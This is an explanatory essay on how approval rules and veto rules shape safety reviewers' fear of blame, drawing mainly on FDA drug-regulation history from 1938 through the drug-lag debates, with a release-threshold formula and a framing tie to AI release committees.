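# Blame and reviewer incentives under approval rules and veto rules, from drug regulation to AI release decisions

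## The two rules, the two errors and who is blamed

Under an approval rule, a product cannot be released until a safety reviewer says yes, so a reviewer who says nothing blocks the release. Under a veto rule, the release goes ahead unless the reviewer says no. The reviewer may be one person or a committee. Management means the people who want the product released or who answer for the organisation, including, at a government agency, its heads. Much of what researchers know about the two rules comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has had some say over new drugs before their sale since 1938. AI developers now face the same choice of rules when they decide what power a safety committee should have over a model's release.

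Both rules let a reviewer stop a dangerous product. If reviewers cared only about getting the right answer and always had time to find it, the choice between the rules would hardly matter. But reviewers have careers, and other people judge them by what happens after a release or a refusal. Critics of the FDA argue that its approval rule makes reviewers too cautious, because they get in trouble for letting a bad drug onto the market but usually not for keeping a good one off it. A reviewer with only a veto may not be cautious enough, since objecting means a fight with management and saying nothing is easy.

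### What silence does

US drug law contains both rules and applies the approval rule to sales. The section of the U.S. Code on *New drugs* forbids anyone to market a new drug "unless an approval" is in effect. The agency has 180 days to approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing, unless the two agree on more time. If the deadline passes without an answer, the drug stays off the market.

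Trials in people have the opposite default. A company that wants to test a drug files an application with the FDA, and under the federal regulations in the eCFR the application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The director of the reviewing division, or someone acting for the director, issues the order, and the director must then give the company a written explanation within another 30 days. An official who lets the trial start does not have to explain that decision to anyone. In its response to comments on these rules, the FDA conceded that the process gives reviewers little time to decide. A hold reverses the default, so the trial cannot proceed until the agency permits it, however long the agency takes to reply.

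The British Parliament also uses both rules. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to Standing Orders*, affirmative instruments (a kind of secondary legislation) need a vote of both Houses, while negative instruments have effect unless one House rejects them. The House of Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979, as UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* records. Most instruments may deserve to pass, so this record alone doesn't prove that members of Parliament are too deferential. But objecting takes some effort, because a motion from an ordinary member is unlikely to be debated unless many others sign it.

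Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, describe the FDA as a regulator that may veto a company's submission. But the company cannot sell the drug without the FDA's yes, so this is an approval rule as defined above. A reviewer can say no under either rule, and the rules differ only in what happens when the reviewer says nothing.

With the Lautenberg Act of 2016, Congress switched the review of new chemicals from the veto rule to the approval rule. Until then, a manufacturer that had notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical could start production if the review period ended without a finding of unreasonable risk. McLean explains in *Three Years After* that the EPA must now make an express decision on each chemical before manufacture starts. If the agency misses its deadline, it refunds the applicant's fee but must still decide,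 according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). Before the act, the agency would have "dropped" a chemical from review if the only problem was a lack of information, and the manufacturer could then proceed. The EPA must now issue an order restricting such a chemical.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that, among the reviews the EPA completed from 2017 through 2022, the agency typically decided within the initial 90 days less than 10 percent of the time. The change of default does not explain all of the delay. The act also told the EPA to ignore costs when judging risk and to consider uses the manufacturer had not proposed, and GAO pointed to several causes. Some reviews were already running long under the old law: when the act took effect, applicants had agreed to suspend the review period for 199 of the 334 notices under review. But the change did shift the burden of a late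 decision from the public, who had been exposed to whatever risk the chemical carried, to the manufacturer, who now has to wait.

### Two errors, and who hears about them

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. In a harmful release, the reviewer lets out a product that does serious harm. In a wrongful delay, the reviewer blocks or holds up a product whose benefits outweigh its harms. Many authors use the statistical labels "type I" and "type II" for these errors but disagree on which is which. Carpenter and Ting use type I for approving a bad product, while the economist Walter Williams, in Creators' *FDA Policies Kill*, uses it for rejecting or delaying a good one.

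Economists have long argued that the two errors carry unequal blame. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Milton Friedman argued that an FDA employee who approves another thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, will be reproached and lose their job, while nobody will know about the millions of lives that a rejected drug might have saved. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, written by critics of the agency, explains why. A child who falls ill from a new drug has a name and parents whom reporters can interview, but the parents of a child who dies for want of an unapproved drug probably never learn that the drug exists. Approving a harmful drug therefore tends to be corrected through complaints and lawsuits, while failing to approve a good one can go on for years without anyone pressing for a change.

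Henry Miller, a physician, worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, he recalled, his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign. If something went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." This is one man's recollection, and Miller became a prominent critic of the agency. In his account, the reviewers wanted to approve the drug, and their supervisor was the one who feared blame.

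Most people who make this argument want a weaker FDA, so it calls for some care. Support from regulators themselves counts for more. Current and former officials at the European and British drug agencies wrote in a scientific journal that regulators can be too risk averse because they want to avoid highly publicised adverse events, according to BioCentury's *EMA officials say regulators may be too risk averse*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, repeats the point about FDA staff almost as settled fact. Neither paper measures how large the effect is.

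The contrast between named and unnamed victims is also less clean than the story of the sick child suggests. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes in patients taking it as in the control group. An FDA epidemiologist estimated that the drug caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths over about four years. Heart attacks are common without Vioxx, so most of these victims were as hard to identify individually as the victims of delay, though the epidemiologist at least had a population that had taken the drug. The usual example of harm from delay is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one of them caused over 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call this claim plausible but note that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication.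 Such estimates contributed to the long dispute over the drug lag, the delay between a drug's availability abroad and its availability in the United States.

The blame asymmetry, the gap between the blame a reviewer expects for a harmful release and for a wrongful delay, depends partly on who is watching. Patients with AIDS organised, and FDA officials drew some criticism for withholding drugs from them. Carpenter and Ting note that disease advocacy groups tend to care about delay and consumer safety groups about harmful approvals. Where the loudest group wants approval, reviewers can expect more blame for delay than for a harmful release. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled regulators who mean well but want to avoid criticism, and who therefore make decisions that keep interest groups quiet. An earlier version of the paper explains that this helps the regulated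 firm, because the firm publicises decisions that go against it and regulators who worry about their next job rule in its favour more often. In data on US electricity regulation, shorter terms of office went with fewer reviews of electricity rates and higher household prices, as the model predicts. This is a correlation across states, which differ in many other ways.

Blame can change reviewers' behaviour even when it is not public. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026) summarises a study of offices at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, after episodes that damaged the commission's reputation. The offices at fault stepped up enforcement both when the public learned which they were and when only the commission's leadership and Congress knew. The study covers enforcement, not product release decisions, but it is relevant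 to reviewers inside a company, whose conduct outsiders seldom see.

### The release threshold

A simple formula turns this argument into something more exact. Let p be the probability that a product will do serious harm. Let a be the blame a reviewer expects for a harmful release and d the blame for a wrongful delay, and suppose that correct decisions bring no blame. Letting the product out then carries an expected blame of p × a, and stopping it carries (1 − p) × d. A reviewer who wants as little blame as possible lets the product out when

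p × a ≤ (1 − p) × d, which is the same as p ≤ d / (a + d).

The right-hand side is the release threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which the reviewer will still allow the product's release. Society's threshold has the same form but uses the real loss from each error instead of the blame.

The formula has a long history in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* recounts how Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a general version, in which the best cut-off for a positive screening result is the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative. If missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should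 act once the probability of disease reaches one third. In a release decision, the alarm corresponds to blocking the product. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* replaces the real losses with the regret the doctor feels, which is the same substitution as using blame.

Dividing top and bottom by d gives 1 / (1 + a/d), so only the ratio of the two kinds of blame matters. If Congress and the press became twice as harsh about every mistake, the threshold wouldn't move. A reviewer is too cautious when a/d is larger than the ratio of the real losses, because the threshold then falls below the correct one, and lets too much through when a/d is smaller. The ratio can also change over a career. In the model of *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an adviser with a higher reputation demands better odds before endorsing a risky project. This result assumes that a visible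 failure hurts an adviser more as their reputation grows, while the reward for a success does not grow enough to make up for it.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful release costs society 3 units and a wrongful delay costs 1. The correct threshold is then 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%.

Suppose the decision now belongs to a reviewer under an approval rule, who expects 9 units of blame for a harmful release, because the reviewer's signature is on it, and 1 for a wrongful delay. The threshold falls to 1 / 10, or 10%. Under a veto rule, a harmful release happens through the reviewer's silence, and blocking the product means confronting management. If the first change halves the blame for a harmful release to 4.5 and the second raises the penalty for a wrongful delay to 3, the threshold becomes 3 / 7.5, or 40%.

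| Whose threshold | Cost of a harmful release | Cost of a wrongful delay | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Reviewer, approval rule | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Reviewer, veto rule | 4.5 | 3 | 40% |

Suppose a product has a 20% chance of serious harm. The expected loss to society is 0.6 if it is released and 0.8 if it is blocked, so it should be released. But the reviewer under the approval rule expects 1.8 units of blame for approving it and 0.8 for blocking it, and blocks it. If the chance of harm is 30%, the expected loss is 0.9 from release and 0.7 from blocking, so the product should be blocked. But the reviewer under the veto rule expects 1.35 units of blame for keeping quiet and 2.1 for objecting, and keeps quiet. This is deference, in which the product is released because management wants it, at a risk the reviewer would otherwise reject.

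Neither change alone makes the reviewer too permissive. If silence halves the blame for a harmful release but confrontation adds no penalty for blocking, the threshold is 1 / 5.5, about 18%, and the reviewer is still too cautious. If confrontation triples the penalty for blocking but silence doesn't reduce the blame, the threshold is 3 / 12, exactly the correct 25%. Moving to a veto could therefore improve decisions in this example, and it makes the reviewer too permissive only because both effects occur together. With the blame for a harmful release at 4.5, the reviewer becomes too permissive once the penalty for blocking exceeds 1.5. Reviewers who also care about the real losses have thresholds closer to the correct one. If a reviewer adds those losses to the blame at equal weight, the threshold is about 14% under the approval rule and 35% under the veto rule.

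Both assumptions about the veto rule are open to doubt. The claim that silence brings less blame has some support from research on omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. But if a memo shows that a reviewer saw the danger and kept quiet, an investigator may judge that reviewer more harshly than one who signed an approval by honest mistake. The greater personal risk of objecting may depend less on the rule than on who employs the reviewer. An FDA official who holds up a company's trial does not work for that company, while a reviewer on the company's payroll can face management's displeasure under either rule.

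The formula also assumes a fixed set of products. Carpenter and Ting show why that is too simple. Companies consider the regulator's likely answer when they decide what to submit and how much testing to do first, so a different threshold would bring in a different set of products.

The example is only a hypothesis about which way each rule pushes a reviewer, and testing it takes evidence from actual reviewers. Drug regulation offers the longest run of that evidence, because from 1938 to 1962 a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA objected in time, and after 1962 it needed the agency's approval first.

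## 1938 to 1962: Drugs sold unless the FDA objected

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans, and the following June Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that wanted to sell a new drug now had to file an application with full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect without FDA approval on the sixtieth day after filing, unless the agency had sent the company a written notice postponing the date. The agency could postpone it to no later than 180 days after filing.

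The agency could also refuse the application, which took more work. Before the application took effect, the agency had to notify the company, offer a hearing and then make one of four findings: that the safety tests were inadequate, that the results showed the drug to be unsafe or failed to show it was safe, that the manufacturing methods were inadequate, or that there was too little information to judge its safety. The company could appeal to a federal court.

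The FDA could stop a drug because of doubts about its safety, without proving it dangerous, if it acted before the application took effect, normally 60 days after filing. After that, it could take the drug off the market only if it found that new experience or new tests showed the drug to be unsafe, or that the application contained a false statement.

On its history page, the FDA describes the 1938 system as "pre-market approval". The company did have to show that its drug was safe, but the description leaves out that the drug could be sold if the agency did not object. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, gave some of the reasons Congress did not go further. He had helped draft the original bill in 1933, when the FDA mostly looked for violations after they had happened. He thought that a licensing system, if it could be made to work, would protect consumers far better.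 But industry had fought even the milder bill for five years, and he concluded that a more ambitious one could not have passed. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to solve the scientific and administrative problems of licensing.

### The thalidomide application

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill sold without a prescription in West Germany since 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960. According to Warsh (2018), the agency considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey.

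Kelsey had started work on 1 August. In her *Autobiographical Reflections*, published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill. At about the same time, they gave her an application for an enema. "It did get marketed, so I must have approved it," she said. But under the 1938 act a drug could go on sale without anyone approving it, so the enema's sale does not show that she approved it.

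FDA staff knew that a drug could be sold if they did not object in time. On the fifty-ninth day after an application arrived, someone would check that a letter had gone out if there was any cause for concern. Kelsey understood that the deadline had once passed unnoticed. The agency had only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, and several worked half-time. Under a veto rule, a shortage of reviewers makes a bad drug more likely to reach the market, while under an approval rule it delays good drugs.

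Three people reviewed the thalidomide application, and any one of them could hold it back. Kelsey reviewed the studies in patients, the chemist Lee Geismar reviewed the drug's composition and manufacture, and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama reviewed the animal tests. All three found problems. Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in the company's translations. Oyama thought the drug might look harmless in animals only because they absorbed so little of it. Kelsey found that the roughly thirty doctors' reports were mostly testimonials and did not support the company's claims.

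On 10 November 1960, the fifty-ninth day, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* lists the faults her letter identified, including incomplete animal and human studies and a lack of work on long-term safety. The letter gave the FDA another 60 days without approving or refusing the drug.

The act's section on new drugs does not mention incomplete applications, and it allowed postponement only until day 180. But by calling an application incomplete, a reviewer could restart the review period each time the company resubmitted. Thalidomide was under review for about 540 days, three times the statutory limit. Each delay required a new letter with specific reasons. Reviewers were not supposed to put an application aside and declare it incomplete on the last day, although the first thalidomide letter went out at the last moment.

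The next reason came from a letter in the *British Medical Journal*, which Kelsey read in late January or early February 1961 because a mail strike had delayed the 31 December issue. It reported painful tingling in the arms and feet of patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more information and more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, the company's contact man, told her that he had noticed the letter at about the same time, but he had not mentioned it in their phone calls until she asked. He then went to Europe and reported that the nerve damage was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey was not impressed, and asked the company to question every American doctor who had given patients the drug for a long period. Several cases of nerve damage turned up.

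In April the company argued instead that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates, the sleeping pills then in use, because people could not kill themselves with it. Kelsey thought there was some truth in this but that it did not outweigh the unknowns about the drug. On 25 May she wrote to Murray that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage and not disclosed it forthrightly. Murray thought the letter "slightly libelous".

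The nerve damage led her to ask about pregnancy. A few months of the drug could harm an adult, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. Doctors had recently learned that some drugs harmed newborns, and several of her FDA colleagues were already worried about this. Merrell had studied the drug only in women in late pregnancy. It refused to run a longer study but offered to put a warning on the label.

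### Pressure from the company

Merrell had hoped to have thalidomide on sale by Christmas 1960, apparently the best season for sedatives. By late 1961 it was about to miss a second Christmas. Kelsey said the company was "writing letters and telephoning," in an interview that the Los Angeles Times (2015) quotes. In September 1961 Merrell brought the doctors who had tested the drug for it to a meeting with the FDA, which some of them thought was being obstructive. Kelsey called such meetings an ordeal. The criticism stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody there had the data to answer.

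On 30 November 1961 Murray phoned to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey said she was very surprised. Her objections had been "on theoretical grounds", and she had not expected missing arms or legs. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. According to the Los Angeles Times, the drug harmed an estimated 10,000 babies in more than 40 countries.

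If the FDA had not objected within the first 60 days, Merrell could have sold the drug in the United States for about a year before news of the birth defects arrived from Germany. Kelsey's caution also risked little harm by comparison, because patients already had other sleeping pills. It was therefore right to release the drug only if the probability of serious harm was low, even before anyone knew about the birth defects.

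The case shows that a reviewer with a veto can hold out against a determined company, but Kelsey had some advantages. Merrell did not employ her. A letter calling an application incomplete was a fairly mild objection, since it asked for more evidence without declaring the drug dangerous. Her supervisor, Ralph Smith, joined her in a meeting with Murray about the nerve damage. Even so, in a memo to FDA officials after a later meeting with the company, she warned that other reviewers who did not want to quit might find it expedient to yield to the pressure. The reply was that pressure went with the job. She later said that an experienced bureaucrat would not have written the memo.

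Kelsey's review of thalidomide is also the most famous drug review in American history, and it became famous because she objected. A reviewer who let a dubious application take effect would not have had to write anything, so deference under the 1938 act is much harder to find in the record. Kelsey was shocked by the poor evidence in many applications, which suggests that reviewers had plenty of chances to let weak ones through, but her account doesn't show how often they did.

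### What Congress changed in 1962

Congress had been arguing over drug law for five or six years. Kelsey recalled that the fight "suddenly melted away" after Morton Mintz reported the thalidomide story in the *Washington Post*. The Drug Amendments of 1962 became law on 10 October.

| | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| If the FDA does not answer | The company may sell the drug from day 60 | The drug stays off the market |
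| Time to decide | 60 days, or up to 180 after a written notice | 180 days, or longer if the company agrees |
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and effective |
| Removing a drug already on sale | The FDA must find it unsafe, or find a false statement in the application | The FDA may also act if new evidence means the drug is no longer shown to be safe, or if evidence that it works is lacking |
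| Trials in people | Exempt from the sales rule, under agency regulations | The FDA may demand test results before a trial begins |

The amendments required companies to show that a drug was effective with "substantial evidence", which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including studies in patients.

In *Deadly Overcaution*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that wants a weaker FDA, calls the effectiveness requirement ironic because thalidomide was a safety problem and the FDA had already kept it off the market under the 1938 act. The 1938 act did prevent sales, but Kelsey's first objection was that the studies in patients didn't support what Merrell claimed for the drug. Better studies of whether a drug works also tend to reveal more about its harms.

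The approval requirement and the effectiveness requirement took effect on the same day, so it is hard to separate their effects. Researchers later found longer reviews and fewer new drugs after 1962. The approval requirement could explain part of this, because a reviewer who fell behind now delayed a drug instead of letting it go on sale. But companies also had to run more trials, and reviewers had more to read, both of which would have slowed drugs down even under the old rule.

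Thalidomide may have changed reviewers' behaviour without any new law. In August 1962, two months before the amendments passed, Kelsey received the President's Award for Distinguished Federal Civilian Service. Allies of Senator Estes Kefauver, who was behind the drug bill, had nominated her after the government announced that year's list. Every reviewer could now see how much damage a harmful release might do, and that delaying a drug could bring honour. If this led them to expect more blame for a harmful release, their release thresholds would have fallen under either rule.

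The old default was also weaker in practice than on paper, because reviewers could block a drug they seriously doubted by repeatedly calling its application incomplete. The switch to required approval probably mattered more for drugs that raised milder doubts or that nobody had found time to examine properly. Separating its effect from those of the other changes would require a case in which the default changed but the standard of proof did not.

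### Trials still go ahead unless the FDA objects

Thalidomide reached American patients through trials. The 1938 act let the FDA exempt drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts, and Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors. The company assured some of them that sales would soon begin and that careful record-keeping did not matter much. The FDA knew of only thirty or forty of these doctors until April 1962, when it asked for the full list. It eventually learned of about seventeen deformed children born in the United States, about half of whose mothers had got the drug overseas. Kelsey did not think the count was complete.

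Kelsey's veto over sales had therefore not protected patients in trials. The 1962 amendments let the FDA require the results of animal and other early tests before a company gave a new drug to people. They also required doctors to get patients' consent unless they judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests. Regulations issued in 1963 required companies to send the FDA their evidence before the first human test.

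Kelsey became head of the branch that read these submissions, with twelve or thirteen physicians. The branch started with two or three hundred submissions, and by the mid-1970s between 600 and 900 were arriving each year. The load was too large for the staff. Companies also kept handing out drugs widely without much control. With the drug DMSO, the FDA again learned only afterwards which doctors had received it.

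The agency still has only its 30-day veto over new trials, and an official who imposes a clinical hold must give written reasons, much as Kelsey did in her letters to Merrell. A veto is easier to defend for trials than for sales. A trial normally exposes fewer people, under a doctor's supervision, and the FDA can stop it later if patients are harmed, whereas under the 1938 act it had great difficulty removing a drug once it was on sale. Even so, the filing requirement led some companies to run early trials abroad. Kelsey noted that they were using countries such as England, which required no filing for these trials, and that the FDA would accept the data unless it had reason to reject them.

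## 1962 to 1980: Approval before sale and the drug lag argument

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. These are drugs made from a single compound that nobody has sold before, so the count excludes new brands and new mixtures of old drugs. Some economists concluded that the 1962 amendments were keeping useful drugs from patients. Critics such as Milton Friedman added that FDA reviewers were too afraid of approving a harmful drug.

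A shortage of new drugs can have causes other than overly cautious reviewers. The extra trials cost money no matter how cautious the reviewers were, and chemists may already have made the easiest discoveries. The studies from the 1970s provide a good deal of evidence about how much the new law slowed drugs down, but much less about why it did so.

### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs to sell, that this stock grows with the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the drugs they want and the drugs they have. This gives the equation

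n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new chemical entities in a year and N is the number introduced so far. X is prescriptions sold and P is spending on doctors' services, both in logarithms and averaged over three years. The averages are centred two years earlier because a drug took about two years to develop. Peltzman fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict later years. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced about 25 fewer, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

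But the number of new drugs introduced each year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's equation tracks this drop closely, and he treated it as a slump that would have reversed itself. His estimate therefore depends on a recovery that he predicted from 15 years of data and that nobody could observe. If introductions would have stayed at 27 a year anyway, the amendments account for a loss of about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. As a check, he compared 42 groups of drugs in 1960–62 and again found that market conditions could not explain the later fall, although the equation for this comparison explained only 14 percent of the variation between groups.

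The choice of starting years can also make the fall look larger. A 1985 review published by the Cato Institute repeats a comparison of 50 new drugs a year in 1955–60 with 17 a year in 1965–70. This comparison leaves out the low years just before the amendments.

The loss of new drugs would have done no harm if the missing drugs didn't work, so Peltzman tested whether earlier drugs had worked. He reasoned that if companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them. He therefore compared new drugs' sales one year and four years after their introduction. Those from 1960–62 held 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories at both points. He concluded that patients had wasted only about $0.4 million in the first year on drugs that disappointed them, while the new drugs gave them about $43 million of value beyond the price they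 paid. Over the lifetime of the missing drugs, he put the net loss to consumers at $300 million to $400 million for each year the amendments were in force. Including a small rise in drug prices from weaker competition, he estimated that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

This test is valid only if four years of ordinary use will reveal a drug that doesn't work. That is doubtful, because many patients recover anyway and a single doctor may see few people with the same illness. Congress required controlled studies for much the same reason.

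Peltzman also used the American Medical Association's published drug evaluations as a check that doesn't depend on prescribing habits. Of 80 new drugs from 1960–62, he classed eight as possibly ineffective and eight as no better than cheaper alternatives. Of 94 drugs from 1964–70, he classed two and seven that way. The doubtful share fell from 20 percent to about 10 percent, so the amendments may well have kept out some poor drugs. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how doctors used the doubtful drugs, he estimated the saving at $100 million to $150 million a year, and he thought the true figure was less than half of that because demand for these drugs was already falling. By his estimates, the loss from missing drugs was still larger.

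He left drug safety to a separate study, where he concluded that counting unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs increased the loss. The 1973 estimate excludes any disaster like thalidomide that the amendments may have prevented.

### Britain as a comparison

William Wardell, at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that reached patients in the United States and Britain. According to the figures Peltzman took from him, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. These counts helped make the case for a drug lag, but they don't show which country's patients did better, because new drugs could also do harm, as thalidomide had in Britain.

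Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the amendments from other causes. They objected that Peltzman had attributed everything his equation did not explain to the law. Earlier research might have used up the best opportunities, thalidomide had made doctors and companies warier of new drugs, and better science had made safety testing more expensive. These changes should have affected Britain too, but Britain, which began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963, did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

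They measured how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and introduced for every million dollars of research spending about five years earlier.

| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar had fallen to about a sixth of its 1960–61 level in the United States and about a third in Britain. After Britain tightened its drug law in 1971, the British figure fell faster than the American one.

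They then assumed that, without the amendments, American output per dollar would have fallen at the British rate of 15 percent a year. The remaining drop was 0.85 in logarithms, which means that the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by about 2.3. Another version gave a factor of about 1.9. It replaced the before-and-after comparison with the time the FDA took to approve a drug, which rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Across all versions, the factor ranged from 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

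Grabowski and colleagues tried to err toward a low estimate by counting all of Britain's decline as unrelated to regulation, even though British companies also developed drugs for the American market. But they had only two years of British data from before 1962, which may have pushed the estimate up. They also counted all of 1962 as a year under the amendments, which may have had the same effect, because the amendments became law only in October and the number of new drugs was already low by then.

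This is better evidence than Peltzman's, and it is hard to deny after seeing it that the amendments slowed drug development. But it can't separate the effect of the approval rule from that of the demand for proof of effectiveness, and it reveals little about reviewers, because many drugs dropped out before any reviewer could refuse them. In the 1950s, about two out of three drugs that entered trials in patients failed to reach the market; by the 1970s, more than nine out of ten failed. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation had also become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

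Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner from 1973 to 1976, defended the agency. In a speech to the National Press Club on 29 October 1974, he argued that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. He also told senators that the number of new drugs was falling in England, France and Germany, as one would expect in a maturing industry. Grabowski and colleagues replied that most lists of important drugs, including an earlier one from the FDA, showed a decline. Drugs introduced in the preceding five years accounted for 20 percent of sales in 1961 but only 5.5 percent in 1971. They added that much of the fall in Britain came from drugs discovered in the United States, which the amendments would have affected.

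### Schmidt, Miller and the fear of hearings

Critics of the FDA often repeat another remark by Schmidt. In their account, he said he could find no case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while the hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. The remark probably comes from the same National Press Club speech, *The FDA Today: Critics, Congress, and Consumerism*.

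Schmidt had recently been through such hearings. According to the Ford Library, a group of FDA employees had complained to Congress about how the agency worked, and he and several deputies had to respond to the complaints soon after he took office. The U.S. Senate (1974) record lists him as a witness on 16 August, about ten weeks before the speech. Citeline's *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)* reports that Senator Edward Kennedy was investigating whether FDA reviewers favoured industry.

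Schmidt was under this kind of attack and had good reason to complain that Congress was one-sided, but his remark is still strong evidence that the FDA's leadership expected more blame for approving a harmful drug than for wrongly delaying a good one. It does not show whether reviewers refused good drugs as a result, and Schmidt himself denied that the supply of important drugs had shrunk.

Henry Miller's account of the insulin review comes closer to showing fear of blame, because a supervisor who agreed that the drug was safe and effective refused to sign. In the fuller version that the Hoover Institution published, Miller persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign after the supervisor went on vacation. The two officials reached different decisions on the same evidence. When approval needs several signatures, one frightened official can hold up a drug, but a more senior official may be willing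 to take the blame.

Miller's example of what reviewers fear is the 1976 swine flu vaccine. It prevented the flu but caused temporary paralysis in a small number of patients, a risk nobody knew about when the FDA approved the vaccine.

Miller also criticises the FDA's response to the death of a patient in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The agency stopped that trial, the university's other gene therapy studies and similar studies elsewhere before anyone had established the cause of death. The FDA has only a veto over trials, so if Miller is right that it was too cautious, a veto rule doesn't prevent excessive caution once a death has made the danger public. But Miller wanted to hand much of the FDA's work to private reviewers, and he chose cases that supported his proposal. They show that fear of blame can delay a drug, but not how often it does.

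Peltzman found similar caution in hospitals. Many large hospitals had a committee that drew up a list of drugs, and they encouraged or required their doctors to prescribe from it, much like an approval rule. One year after their introduction, new drugs from 1960–62 made up 14 percent of sales in their categories outside hospitals but only 5.6 percent of hospital purchases. Three years later the shares were 13.6 and 11.8 percent, as hospitals eventually bought the drugs that doctors outside had prescribed from the start. Peltzman suggested that a large institution may fear a mistake that affects many patients and becomes widely known, though he thought the committees might just have been slow.

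### Killing a patient and failing to save one

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA shows omission bias, giving more weight to deaths that a drug causes than to deaths that occur because a drug is unavailable. They attribute this partly to psychology, since people tend to mind an increase in risk more than they value an equal reduction, and partly to the agency's wish to avoid blame.

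In their model, a drug saves a patient with probability i and kills the patient with probability r. Let w be how much worse it is to be killed by the drug than to die without it. The drug is worth taking if

i ≥ r × w.

If the weight w is 1, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser think it should be, any drug that saves more people than it kills is acceptable. If w is 1.5, a drug that kills 10 percent of patients must save at least 15 percent. The drug can kill at most 1 / (1 + w) of the patients it either saves or kills, which is 50 percent when w is 1 and 40 percent when w is 1.5. The weight w plays the same role as the blame ratio a/d in the formula for the release threshold.

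They suspect that the FDA is stricter than this, because a drug may have to meet separate limits for safety and effectiveness. A very effective drug could then fail because of a risk that its benefits easily outweigh. Their example is Zeckhauser's wife, who had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors disliked a bone marrow transplant because the treatment killed 4 percent of patients, but when pressed they guessed it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. Choosing the transplant made sense if the guess was right, but the caution in this case came from her doctors, not the FDA.

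Their evidence about the FDA consists mostly of drugs that arrived late. Besides a beta-blocker, they name the cancer drug Eloxatin, which at least 29 countries approved before the FDA did in 2002. They also cite the low share of new drugs first approved in the United States, though this share rose to half after 1997 as reviews became faster. They don't estimate w for the FDA. They suspect that the agency also assumes the worst about uncertain risks, but concede that its conservatism on drugs is "not well documented". Their main evidence of such conservatism comes from the EPA.

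The longer wait was also justified for some late drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report Olson's finding that drugs approved abroad first caused more adverse reactions than drugs the FDA approved first. They suggest that companies may take riskier drugs to other countries first, or that the FDA spends longer on drugs that look risky. Olson also found fewer adverse reactions among drugs that had longer reviews.

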